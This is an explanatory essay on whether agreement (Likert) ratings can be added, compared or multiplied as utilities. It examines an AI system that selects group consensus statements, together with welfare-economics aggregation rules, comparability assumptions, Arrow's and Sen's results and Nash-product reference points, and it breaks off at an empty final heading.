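# Can agreement ratings from different people be added, compared or multiplied as utilities?

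## What is assumed when agreement ratings are added up?

An agreement rating, which survey researchers also call a Likert rating, is a person's answer to a statement on a labelled scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers have long used these ratings to describe opinion, and some AI systems now use them to make a choice. These systems predict how strongly each member of a group would agree with each of several texts, combine the predictions for each text with a formula from welfare economics (the branch of economics that judges how well a society as a whole is doing), and put forward the text with the highest result. Economists devised these formulas for utilities, which are numbers that represent how good an option is for a person or how strongly the person favours it. An agreement rating can replace a utility only under certain assumptions about what people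 mean by their answers.

### A system that chooses a statement for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system of this kind at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. From these opinions, a large language model drafted 16 candidate statements that the group as a whole might accept. A second model, the reward model, used the question and one person's opinion to score how much that person would favour a given candidate. For each candidate, the system combined all the members' scores in a welfare formula, and it kept the candidate with the highest result. The participants then rated their agreement with that candidate and some rival statements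 on the seven-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to test the system and to train the reward model, so the scores in the formula are predictions learned from ratings.

Anyone who combines scores in this way has to say what kind of numbers they are. Bakker and colleagues write, "For simplicity, we assume that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants." Cardinal numbers show the relative size of differences as well as the order, like finishing times in a race, while ordinal numbers show only the order, like finishing places. Numbers are comparable between people, or interpersonally comparable, if it makes sense to set one person's against another's.

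The researchers present the assumption as a convenience, and elsewhere in the paper they handle the ratings more cautiously. They note that the median suits an ordinal scale better than the mean, and they reach the same conclusions when they repeat their main comparison with medians. Their regression analysis uses the order of the seven answers without assuming that they are equally spaced. These precautions apply to the evaluation of the system, but not to the step in which the formula picks a statement for the group.

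### Three rules and three winners

An aggregation rule turns individuals' numbers into a ranking or choice for the group. Three rules recur in this literature. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the highest total or, equivalently, the highest mean. The Rawlsian minimum, named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option whose least satisfied person is best off. The Nash product multiplies the utilities and picks the option with the highest result.

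Suppose that three people, Joan, Karl and Lena, rate three candidate statements.

| Candidate | Joan | Karl | Lena | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | **15** | 49 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | **72** | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

Each rule has a different winner. A has the highest sum, with two people strongly endorsing it and one strongly rejecting it. C has the highest minimum, because everybody is neutral to it. B has the highest product, because the product depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B doubles Lena's number and cuts Joan's and Karl's by only a seventh each, so the product rises. Moving from B to C doubles Lena's number again but cuts the other two by a third each, so the product falls.

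Bakker and colleagues treat the three rules as members of one family. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the welfare of the group is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where α, which is zero or more, expresses aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean. At α = 1 the expression as written breaks down, and the nth root of the product takes its place, which ranks options exactly as the product does. As α grows without limit, W approaches the minimum. In the example the minimum's favourite wins well before that point: at α = 2, A has a welfare of about 2.3, B of 3.6 and C of 4. The choice of α is a moral choice about how much weight the worst-off deserve. But the formula can express that choice only if the u's are the right sort of number to begin with.

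### Four assumptions behind the total

Reading the 15 in the table as an amount of welfare assumes that a rating measures something that matters for welfare. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, complained that some economists used "utility" for both the satisfaction a person gets and the strength of the person's desire, although the two need not be proportional, since people want things that then disappoint them. Agreement with a political statement is even less closely tied to welfare. A non-smoker who lives alone may strongly agree with a ban on smoking in the home and gain nothing from it, while a smoker who ticks "somewhat disagree" stands to lose a lot. A designer can answer that the system is meant to find a text people endorse, so strength of endorsement is the right quantity. That is a reasonable aim, but the formula then maximises endorsement, not welfare, despite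 its name.

Addition also requires that the steps of the scale be equal for any one person, so that the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" is the same as the distance from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". The choice between A and B depends on these two distances, because Joan and Karl each gain the top step if A wins, and Lena gains the bottom step if B wins. Suppose that all three people feel the top step as less than half the size of the bottom one, so that "strongly agree" is given a value of 6.4. A then totals 13.8 and B totals 14, so B now wins even though nobody has changed an answer or an order of preference.

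Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, adding the ratings assumes that a difference of one point means as much in one person's ratings as in another's. This assumption is called comparability in unit. The sum ranks A above B because two people each gain one step and only Lena loses one. But if Lena drives for a living and the statements concern speed limits, one step on her scale may stand for more than two steps on the scales of people who seldom drive. B would then bring the greater total benefit, even though A has the higher sum.

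Comparability in level is a separate assumption that the same number means the same degree of satisfaction for everyone, so that a 4 from Joan and a 4 from Lena put them in the same position. The minimum depends on this assumption because applying it requires identifying the least satisfied person. If one person gives a 7 and another a 1, there may be little doubt who that is. If Karl gives a 4 and Lena a 3, the answer depends on whether her "somewhat disagree" really lies below his "neutral" or she is just sparing with praise. The three rules do not all require the same comparisons, and a rule that does not require common levels may still fail if the ratings lack a common unit.

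### Shift and stretch

Two kinds of difference in how people use the scale can distort these comparisons. Suppose Mark and Nina both like one statement, are indifferent to a second and dislike a third, each as strongly as the other. Mark rates the statements 6, 4 and 2. If Nina rates them 7, 5 and 3, the difference is a shift, because all her ratings are one point higher. If she rates them 7, 4 and 1, the difference is a stretch, because her ratings are three points apart and Mark's are two.

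A person's rating of a statement is modelled as 4 + s + k·v, where v is their view of the statement, positive for liking and negative for disliking. A shift is a difference in s between people, and a stretch is a difference in k. Mark has s = 0 and k = 1, with views of 2, 0 and −2. Nina has s = 1 in the shift case and k = 1.5 in the stretch case. Real people can differ in both at once, and the ends of the scale also limit their ratings, because someone who already answers 7 cannot go higher.

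A shift in one person's ratings means that levels of satisfaction can't be compared between people. Nina appears more satisfied than Mark with every statement, so the minimum always comes from Mark's ratings, although the two are equally satisfied. The shift doesn't change how the statements rank by sum, because Nina adds the same extra point to each one.

Differences in how widely people spread their ratings also distort the sum. Suppose that Nina's views are the exact opposite of Mark's and just as strong. If she used the scale as he does, every statement would total 8 and they would tie, as they should. But if she rates the statements 1, 4 and 7 where Mark rates them 6, 4 and 2, the totals are 7, 8 and 9, and the statement she likes most wins. Because she uses the ends of the scale, her views count 1.5 times as much as Mark's.

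### Why economists doubted such comparisons

A direct way to rule out shift and stretch would be to compare the feelings behind the two sets of answers. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that science could do this. He was objecting to a popular argument that transferring income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because extra income matters less to people the more they have. Robbins accepted that each person can rank alternatives and that an economist can compare one person's ranking with another's. He did not accept that these rankings reflect magnitudes that anyone can compare across people.

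Robbins supported this by comparing two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, they can ask him, or offer him both and watch which he chooses. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, they can ask both men, but each may claim to be the more satisfied, and no further observation will settle it. Robbins concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people".

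The objection applies to agreement scales because they are a careful way of asking. Two people who both tick 7 have given the same answer, but that alone does not show that they hold their views equally strongly. Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions every day, and that in public finance it can be convenient to treat people in similar circumstances as equally capable of satisfaction. He insisted only that this is a convention, to be defended on grounds of convenience or ethics, and not a finding. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod on the question as "very slender". On his view, the assumption that Bakker and colleagues make "for simplicity" is also a convention and needs the same sort of defence.

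According to Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, arguments like Robbins's persuaded economists in the 1930s, and from the 1940s welfare economics fell back on the Pareto comparison, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes everyone better off (or, in a weaker version, someone better off and nobody worse off). This is sometimes enough to choose between two statements. When Bakker and colleagues asked one group whether to ban smoking in the home, its four members rated the system's chosen statement 5, 7, 3 and 7, and rated a draft from a version without the selection step 4, 6, 2 and 4. Every member rated the chosen statement higher, so we can tell which one the group should prefer without comparing one member with another. The Pareto comparison can't rank any of the three statements for Joan, Karl and Lena, because Joan and Karl prefer one statement in each pair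 and Lena prefers the other.

To go further, a group seems to need some way of comparing one person's utility with another's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, gives the intuition that without such comparisons, the minimum could not identify the worst-off person and the sum could not show that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses. A majority vote would choose A without measuring how strongly anyone feels, but the standard utilitarian argument for majority rule implicitly assumes that every voter has the same amount at stake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. That assumption is itself a comparison between people. Where stakes differ, the vote that maximises total utility weights each person by his or her stake, which requires somebody to compare the stakes.

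Most specialists nevertheless reject the claim that comparisons between people are strictly necessary. Baccelli reports that this is because some acceptable rules assume no comparability of welfare, provided that the ranking of two options may also depend on how people regard other options. He agrees with the mathematics but argues that this dependence itself reintroduces comparisons between people.

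## Which aggregation rules need which comparisons between people?

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a test for finding which comparisons between people an aggregation rule relies on. It uses the fact that the same facts can be written in different numbers. For example, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale. To apply this idea to utilities, we first list the changes to people's numbers that would leave the facts about those people the same. We then keep only the rules that rank the options the same way before and after every change on the list. The less we know about how one person's numbers relate to another's, the longer the list is and the fewer rules pass.

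The test works for agreement ratings as well as for utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the numbers can stand for anything that matters about a person's situation, such as life expectancy or a set of opportunities. They add that before anyone can apply a rule, an observer has to choose a set of numbers they regard as comparable, and other people may disagree with the choice. The designer of a rating system makes this choice, perhaps without noticing, by putting the raw answers into a formula.

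### What survives each change

In the table, uᵢ is person i's number for an option, f is any function that keeps larger numbers larger, each a is positive, and each b can be any number. The table combines results collected in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) with a result on the product from *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025), which adapts this theory for engineers dividing up water or road space.

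| Change that should make no difference | Formula | What we can still compare | Rules that pass and treat people alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing change, separate for each person | fᵢ(uᵢ) | One person's order of the options | None |
| Separate multiple and constant | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Also the sizes of one person's differences | None |
| Common multiple, separate constants | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses of different people | Sum |
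| Any common increasing change | f(uᵢ) | Levels of different people | Minimum, median |
| Separate multiples, fixed zero | aᵢuᵢ | Each person's proportional changes | Product |
| Common multiple and constant | a·uᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses | Sum, minimum, median |
| Common multiple, fixed zero | a·uᵢ | Levels, gains and losses, ratios | All of these |

Adding a different constant to each person's utilities doesn't change how the sum ranks options, for the same reason that a shift doesn't. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number scales all gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change whether the gains outweigh the losses. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) reports that d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the sum gives the only ranking that stays the same under both changes, treats people alike and counts every gain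 that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement.

The drawback is that the sum doesn't depend on who is already better off. Shilov and colleagues describe 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last stretch of a journey, where one road is faster than the other. If the planner adds up delays, the total is the same whichever commuters get the fast road, even though the long-distance group has already lost time on the way.

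The minimum and the median use only the order of all the numbers taken together. Applying the same increasing change to everyone's ratings preserves that order, so whoever is worst off, in the middle, best off or in any other position stays there. Blackorby and Bossert list the conditions under which rules that pick a fixed position are the only ones left. All of these rules pass the test, so preferring the minimum requires a separate argument about fairness. Ranking options by the product of their ratings requires a fixed zero, but each person's ratings can be multiplied by a different positive number without changing the ranking, because every option's product is multiplied by the same amount.

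The example of Joan, Karl and Lena shows that multiplying one person's numbers can change which statement wins. If we code the seven possible answers from 0 to 6 instead of from 1 to 7, they give A the numbers 6, 6 and 0, B the numbers 5, 5 and 1, and C the numbers 3, 3 and 3. The sums are 12, 11 and 9, so A still wins. If we learned that one of Lena's points stands for three of anybody else's, we might triple her numbers. The sums would then be 12, 13 and 15, and C would win. The order of the three statements reverses even though nobody has changed an answer and Lena's own preferences keep the same order and relative spacing.

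Other changes upset other rules:

| Numbers used | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers coded 1 to 7 | A | B | C |
| Answers coded 0 to 6 | A | C | C |
| Coded 0 to 6, Lena's numbers tripled | C | C | B and C |
| Coded 1 to 7, 3 added to Lena's numbers | A | A | B |
| Coded 1 to 7, but "strongly agree" worth 6.4 | B | B | C |

The product's choice changes from B to C when the lowest answer is coded as 0 instead of 1, a decision that whoever sets up the data file normally makes for convenience. The minimum's choice is the same under both codings and with the smaller top step, but it changes to B if Lena's answers are all three points higher. The median picks A in every row, but only because Joan and Karl give identical answers, which makes their shared answer the median. If Joan's answers on the 1–7 coding were all three points lower, A and C would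 tie.

### Why equal steps are not enough

Suppose each person's own steps are equal, but we know nothing about how different people's steps or starting points relate (the case aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ). We can then say more than rankings allow, for example that someone prefers one statement to a second by twice as much as they prefer the second to a third. Sen showed that this extra information is of no use under the conditions the economist Kenneth Arrow set out in 1951.

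Arrow considered a group choosing among at least three options and asked for a rule with these properties:

- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the members' views are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on what people think of those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
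- There is no dictator, meaning no person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings has all four properties. Majority voting, for example, fails because it can produce cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof that allowing each person a separate multiple and constant leads back to the same result. Independence means that a comparison of A and B can use only two numbers from each person. Lena's are 1 and 2 on the original coding. With a multiple of 49 and a constant of −48, they become 1 and 50. Other choices can turn them into any two numbers, as long as the second is larger, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. If all these versions are equivalent, the size of Lena's gap has no meaning, and we can use only the fact that she prefers B.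 The same is true of everybody else, so only rankings are left and Arrow's theorem applies.

Lena's ratings also show that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, and this is true whichever multiple and constant we choose. But calculating this ratio requires her ratings of all three statements, and under independence we can't use ratings of C when we rank A against B. Some rules give up independence to use this information, for example by rescaling each person's ratings by their own highest and lowest answers.

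Shilov and colleagues describe a milder departure from independence, in which the ranking of two options may also depend on a fixed benchmark, such as the outcome if the group reaches no agreement. The product of everyone's gains over that benchmark then passes the test. A rule that keeps full independence, treats people alike and respects unanimous preferences requires people's scales to have something in common.

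### The choice of inequality aversion is also a choice about measurement

Bakker and colleagues offer a whole range of rules through the parameter α in their welfare formula W. For positive numbers, the formula ranks options in the same order as

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α other than 1, and Σ log uᵢ for α = 1.

In this form, a small gain to a person at level u counts in proportion to u^(−α). At α = 0 it counts the same for everybody. At α = 1 it counts seven times as much for someone at 1 as for someone at 7, and at α = 2 it counts 49 times as much. When α is above 0, these relative weights depend on the ratio of 7 to 1. If we code the same two answers as 6 and 0, the weight at the bottom of the scale becomes infinite.

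Moving α therefore changes what the numbers have to mean:

| α | Rule | Changes that leave its ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum or mean | Common multiple, separate constants |
| 1 | Product | Separate multiples, fixed zero |
| Any other positive value | Intermediate rules | Common multiple, fixed zero |
| Without limit | Minimum | Any common increasing change |

Intermediate values of α need both a common unit and a meaningful zero, while each of the three well-known rules can do without at least one of these. In the running example, with answers coded 1 to 7, A wins for values of α up to about 0.46, B wins from there to about 1.28, and C wins above that. With the same answers coded 0 to 6, the winner changes at about 0.24 and 0.91. A designer who chooses α = 0.3 on fairness grounds therefore gets A with the first coding and B with the second.

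Bakker and colleagues defend the formula by noting that any welfare function with six desirable properties belongs to this family. Blackorby and Bossert state a closely related theorem with five conditions. The rule must treat people alike, count any change that benefits someone and harms nobody as an improvement, respond smoothly to small changes, and ignore people who are equally well off under both options. It must also give the same ranking when everybody's numbers are multiplied by the same factor. The first four conditions are ethical or keep the rule mathematically well behaved, but the fifth is about measurement, and it determines much of the form that functions in the family take.

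If we replace that last condition with the requirement that the ranking stay the same when we add the same constant to everybody's numbers, we get the Kolm–Pollak rules. They rank options by −Σ e^(−γuᵢ), where a higher γ means more concern for people at the bottom, and by the plain sum when γ is zero. For Joan, Karl and Lena, they choose A when γ is below about 0.14, B up to about 0.35 and C beyond that, whether the answers start at 0 or at 1. The rules do depend on the unit, so changing from a 0–6 coding to a 0–60 coding would require dividing γ by ten to keep the same rankings.

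A cautious designer might want a rule that depends on neither the zero nor the unit of a shared scale. For groups of three or more, Blackorby and Bossert report that if we add a weak requirement of equity and keep the condition about unaffected people, the only rules left are the sum (with some freedom in breaking ties) and leximin, which excludes any intermediate degree of inequality aversion. Leximin is the minimum with ties broken by the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards.

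If we drop the condition about unaffected people, there is room for a compromise. Shilov and colleagues mention rules that mix the mean with the position of the worst-off person, which in terms of ratings is

(1 − w) × mean + w × minimum,

with w between 0 and 1. This rule gives the same ranking under any common multiple and constant. In the example A wins if w is below a quarter and C wins if it is above, while at exactly a quarter all three statements tie. For someone who wants to weigh total agreement against the worst-off member, it assumes less about the scale than an intermediate α does.

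It is harder to judge how much the choice matters in practice in Bakker and colleagues' own system. During training, they drew α at random from a log-normal distribution, which gives only positive values and almost never exactly 1. The scores used to select statements during training therefore had to be meaningful in the most demanding sense, although the main results use α = 0. When they later compared welfare functions in an experiment, they found no reliable difference in the average or minimum agreement rating. This suggests that α made little difference to the statements people saw in that setting. It doesn't show that the scores had a proper zero or a common unit, because rules can pick the same winner for other reasons, such as similarity between the candidates.

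### Real changes and changes of scale

Sen's test requires the ranking to stay the same under certain changes in the utility numbers. Such a change can come from a different unit of measurement or from a change in people's lives, and Sen noticed in 1977 that the test doesn't distinguish between the two. If everyone's utility number doubles, either everyone is better off or someone has halved the unit, and the test requires the same ranking in both cases.

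Morreau and Weymark illustrate this with two people whose utilities are 40 and 70 under option x and 50 each under option y. Their rule maximises the sum if everyone has at least 25, the acceptable minimum, and otherwise chooses the option that is best for the worst-off person. It chooses x, which has a total of 110 against 100 for y. If everyone's welfare really falls by half, the utilities become 20 and 35 under x and 25 each under y. One person is then below the minimum under x, so the rule switches to y.

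If somebody then halves the unit, the numbers return to 40 and 70 for x and 50 and 50 for y, but the acceptable minimum is now 50 and y is still the right choice. The same numbers have led to x in one case and y in the other. Sen's framework can't allow for this difference because it doesn't record what the numbers mean.

Morreau and Weymark solve this by attaching a scale to each person's numbers, which specifies the possible values and how to interpret them. A rule then has to give the same ranking only when we change the numbers and their interpretation together. We can choose any reasonable rule for one scale, and the requirement only determines how to translate it to another. For instance, if we define the product on answers coded 1 to 7, the equivalent rule for answers coded 0 to 6 is the product of uᵢ + 1, and B wins under both.

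This stops the winner from changing with the coding, but the designer still has to explain why "strongly disagree" should count as 1 and not 0. Arrow's theorem also no longer applies, because the interpretation of the scales adds information that people's rankings leave out.

Nebel (2023) goes further in *Ethics without numbers* and removes the numbers. Rules apply directly to how good things are for people, and the theory specifies which comparisons of these values make sense. A rule's results therefore can't depend on an arbitrary choice of how to code the values as numbers. A change to everybody's values is always a real change, and it isn't obvious that the group's ranking should ignore it.

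One of his examples is a rule that works well with agreement scales. It counts the people above some threshold and breaks ties by comparing the worst-off person under each option, then the next worst. With "neutral" as the threshold, A and B each have two people above it and C has none, and B wins the tie because Lena's 2 for B is higher than her 1 for A. The rule uses only the order of the answers, yet it fails Sen's test for that case. If we change every "neutral" to "somewhat agree" and leave the other answers alone, the order stays the same, but C now has three people above the threshold and wins. Nebel would say that C should win, since everyone has come to agree with it. He compares using the threshold to collecting only rocks above a certain hardness, which requires only that rocks can be ordered by hardness.

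Nebel sees some merit in the requirement. A theory without special thresholds is simpler, and we may be unable to tell apart two situations that differ by a uniform change in everyone's values. If the group's ranking depended on that difference, we might never know the correct ranking. Nebel replies that the correct ranking doesn't have to be knowable, and that many pairs of options would still be easy to rank. This is a fair defense of a moral theory, but it is less help to a system that has to put one statement forward, because the system can use only what people's answers reveal.

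### Do shared labels make the requirement unnecessary?

On an agreement scale, everybody chooses from the same seven labels. It would be odd to require a rule to ignore what these labels mean, as we do when we allow a separate increasing change to each person's ratings. If "agree" expresses the same attitude whoever chooses it, we can compare levels between people and use the minimum, the median or Nebel's threshold rule.

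Even then, the labels don't show how far apart the answers are. Morreau and Weymark mention self-reported health, which researchers often score from 5 for "excellent" down to 1 for "poor". Since the answers only have an order, scores of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid. The spacing of the seven agreement answers also needs a separate defence.

The labels may not mean the same thing to everyone. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a theory of group decisions based on grades, argue that people who use a common set of grades come to understand them in the same way over time. Morreau and Weymark find this plausible, but they note that the theory has no formal account of what grades mean, so it is unclear exactly what the claim means. The claim also fits wine judges, who grade together for years, better than the people in the study by Bakker and colleagues, who recruited new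 participants for every session and kept each session to an hour or less.

There is still a good reason for something like Sen's test, and it doesn't depend on the view that Nebel rejects. If we can't tell whether Lena's "agree" expresses the same attitude as Karl's, a rule whose result depends on the answer is partly arbitrary. But assuming we know nothing about how their ratings compare is as hard to defend as assuming they compare perfectly. The test with separate multiples requires a rule to give the same result whether Lena's numbers are tripled or multiplied by a thousand, and no one would seriously propose a factor of a thousand for two people reading the same labels.

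A more reasonable requirement is that the winner should stay the same under the differences in scale use that people actually show. In the example, A has the highest sum as long as one of Lena's points is worth less than two of Joan's or Karl's, so the case for A depends on whether differences of that size are common.

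## Is the Nash product immune to differences in scale use?

If we multiply the ratings, the winner doesn't depend on how much one of Lena's points is worth compared with one of Joan's. This is the main technical argument for multiplying ratings instead of adding them, and the proof takes two lines. Write u₁(x), …, uₙ(x) for the ratings of statement x, and multiply each person's ratings by a positive constant of their own, aᵢ. Then

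a₁u₁(x) × … × aₙuₙ(x) = (a₁ × … × aₙ) × (u₁(x) × … × uₙ(x)).

The first bracket on the right is the same for every statement, so it scales all the products by the same factor and does not change their order.

*FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system for recommending food to households, gives this proof and an example in which the sum behaves differently. Two people share two foods, one each. The first person values the foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second values them at 0.2 and 0.5. Maximizing the sum gives the first food to the first person, for a total of 0.6 against 0.5. If we double the first person's numbers, the totals become 0.7 and 0.8, so the two people swap foods. Maximizing the product gives the first person the second food both times, by 0.06 to 0.05 before the doubling and by 0.12 to 0.10 after. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows a similar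 contrast for games. It measures how much a group loses when each member acts alone. Rescaling one player's utility changes this measure if welfare is a sum, but not if welfare is a product.

This immunity also means that the Nash product doesn't reflect one person's larger stake. If Lena drives for a living and a speed limit matters ten times as much to her as to the others, multiplying her numbers by ten to account for this doesn't change which option has the highest product.

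### The missing zero

The proof covers only differences that multiply a person's numbers by a constant. The sum has a similar limit, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show. They consider continuous rankings that count every gain that harms nobody as an improvement. If such a ranking stays the same when a separate constant is added to each person's numbers, it must be based on a weighted sum. If all the numbers are positive and the ranking stays the same when each person's numbers are multiplied by a separate positive constant, it must be based on a weighted product. Treating people equally makes the weights equal. The two results are linked because taking logarithms turns products into sums and multiples into added constants.

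Shifting all of one person's ratings by the same amount can change how options rank by Nash product, but not how they rank by sum. Stretching one person's ratings can change the ranking by sum. It leaves the ranking by product unchanged only if the stretch starts from zero, and an agreement scale has no natural zero.

That is why recoding the answers from 1–7 to 0–6 changed the statement with the highest product from B to C. The products for A, B and C went from 49, 72 and 64 to 0, 25 and 27. Some questionnaires use −3 to 3, which puts "neutral" at zero. The products are then −27, −8 and 0, so C wins again, but the products are no longer meaningful because two rejections multiply to a positive number. A fourth statement that Joan and Karl strongly reject and Lena strongly endorses would score (−3) × (−3) × 3 = 27 and beat all the others. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which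 uses the average logarithm of utility in place of the product, notes that Nash welfare is well defined only for strictly positive utilities.

The winner also depends on how far above zero we place "strongly disagree", if every further step adds one point. C wins if the distance is below about 0.24 points, B wins from there to about 4.5, and A wins beyond that. When zero is far below the scale, a one-point gain is a similar percentage for everybody, so the product starts to behave like the sum. We can't determine the right distance from the wording of the seven answers.

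Economists usually recommend the Nash product for problems where the subject matter determines what zero utility means. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls the product a sensible compromise between the sum and an egalitarian rule, and restricts this part of the theory to positive utilities. In most of his examples, zero is the lowest feasible level. Utility may be the amount of a vitamin that a person gets from a share of fruit, for instance, which can't fall below zero. The bottom of an agreement scale isn't a zero of this kind, because a person who strongly disagrees with one statement may well find another one worse.

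The missing zero also undermines the Nash product's immunity to stretch. People who favour the ends of an agreement scale stretch their answers outwards from the middle, which isn't the same as multiplying them when the scale is coded 1–7. For example, Mark's ratings are 6, 4 and 2, and Nina holds equal but opposite views. If she uses the scale as he does, she answers 2, 4 and 6. The products are then 12, 16 and 12, so her favourite ties with his. If she uses the end points and answers 1, 4 and 7, the products are 6, 16 and 14, and her favourite moves ahead of his. Measured from "neutral", her wider answers are exactly 1.5 times the narrower ones, so the multiplier would cancel, but we can't rank by the product because some of the numbers are then negative.

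### Why low raters count for more

On a 1–7 coding, a move from 1 to 3 triples the product, while a move from 5 to 7 raises it by 40%. d'Aspremont and Gevers cite a remark by Tsui and Weymark (1997) that, on scales with a fixed zero, one can use percentage changes instead of ratios without altering the conclusion. A two-point increase is a larger percentage change for someone who gives low ratings, so it affects the product more.

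Suppose Mark rates two statements 3 and 1, and Nina rates them 5 and 7. Each prefers a different statement by two points, and both sums are 8. The products are 15 and 7, so the product selects the statement Mark prefers. If Mark is worse off than Nina, someone who chose the product for its concern with inequality would want this result. If he just tends to give low ratings, that habit has given him more influence. The ratings are the same in both cases. People who tend to give high ratings lose influence for the same reason, which is why adding three points to each of Lena's answers changed the product's choice to A, the statement she likes least. The products became 196, 180 and 112.

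Differences in how people space their answers can also change the weight each person has. Suppose that person i's rating is a power of their utility, uᵢ = wᵢ^pᵢ, where w is the utility. The product of the ratings is then

w₁^p₁ × w₂^p₂ × … × wₙ^pₙ,

which is the product of utilities with pᵢ as person i's weight. Someone with p = 2 counts as two people and someone with p = ½ counts as half a person. For the product, a power has the same effect as a multiple has for the sum.

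If Lena's ratings of 1, 2 and 4 are the square roots of her utilities, her utilities are 1, 4 and 16. Taking Joan's and Karl's ratings as their utilities, the products for A, B and C are 49, 144 and 256, so C should win. The product of the ratings picks B because it gives Lena half the weight of the others. A much smaller difference in scale use can also change the result, because B wins on the original ratings only if Lena's weight is between about 0.44 and 1.17 times that of the others. If she deserves more than about 17% extra weight, C wins.

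### Measuring gains from a reference point

The usual repair is to subtract a reference point dᵢ from each person's utility before multiplying:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

John Nash proposed this solution for bargaining in 1950, where dᵢ is the utility person i gets if the bargainers fail to agree. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, Nash justified it partly on the grounds that multiplying each person's utilities by a separate positive number, or adding a separate constant to them, doesn't change the solution.

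The model of scale use from the first section shows why. A rating is 4 + s + k·v, where v is the person's view, s is their shift and k is their stretch. If the reference point is the same person's rating of some fixed alternative, with view v₀, the gain is

(4 + s + k·v) − (4 + s + k·v₀) = k·(v − v₀).

The shift cancels in the subtraction. The stretch multiplies all of that person's gains equally, so it drops out of the ranking, and it no longer matters that the stretch starts from the middle of the scale. But the repair works only if the reference point moves with the person's habits, and someone still has to choose it. The choice matters a great deal for Joan, Karl and Lena:

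| Reference point | Its value for Joan, Karl, Lena | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating the person gives | 4, 4, 1 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| The same, after adding a statement everybody rates 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 25 | **27** |
| "Neutral" | 4, 4, 4 | −27 | −8 | 0 |
| The person's average rating | 5.67, 5.67, 2.33 | −2.4 | −0.04 | 4.6 |
| Status quo, liked a little by Joan and Karl | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | **16** | 12 |
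| Status quo, rated 3 by everybody | 3, 3, 3 | −32 | −9 | **1** |

Using each person's lowest rating as their reference point removes both shift and stretch and requires no extra question. In the example it selects B, the only statement that isn't somebody's least favourite. But the result depends on which other statements are on the list. If we add a statement that everybody rates 1, which has no chance of winning, everybody's reference point drops to 1 and C replaces B. If we remove A instead, B becomes Lena's lowest-rated statement and C is still Joan's and Karl's, so both products are zero and B and C tie.

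d'Aspremont and Gevers mention that the origin could equally be the best alternative, with everything else counted as a loss. The rule would then look for the smallest product of losses. The losses multiply to 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so B goes from first to last when we measure down from each person's favourite instead of up from their least favourite.

"Neutral" is appealing because everybody sees that label. Subtracting 4 leaves s + k·v, so the stretch k still drops out but the shift s remains, and someone who habitually answers high appears to gain from statements they don't care about. In the example, no statement is above neutral for all three people.

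*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) measures each agent's gain from the average of that agent's own utilities, and proves that rescaling each agent's utilities by a separate factor then leaves the best outcome unchanged. It also warns that this protects only the ranking by true utilities. Agents can still manipulate a procedure that depends on the raw size of reported utilities, as the paper shows with a two-agent example. When we measure gains from each person's average in our example, C is the only statement with a positive product, even though Joan and Karl both rate it below their averages. Their two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so anyone who uses the formula must first check that each gain is positive.

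Using the rating of the status quo as the reference point is closest to Nash's idea. Participants would rate the current policy, or the text that stands if the group adopts nothing, on the same scale as the candidates. If they use the scale the same way for that question, both shift and stretch cancel out, and adding or removing candidates doesn't move the reference point.

But the Nash product gives more influence to people who already like the status quo. If everybody rates the status quo 1, C wins by 27 to 25. If Joan and Karl, who both prefer B to C, rate it 2 instead, B wins by 16 to 12. Their gains are now smaller, so each point is a larger share of them. This makes sense in bargaining, where someone with a comfortable fallback can hold out for more. It is harder to defend when a group wants a statement that represents its opinions, because the extra influence goes to people whom existing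 policy already suits. B would also win if Joan and Karl rated the status quo 2 by mistake when they should have rated it 1.

### Vetoes and empty lists

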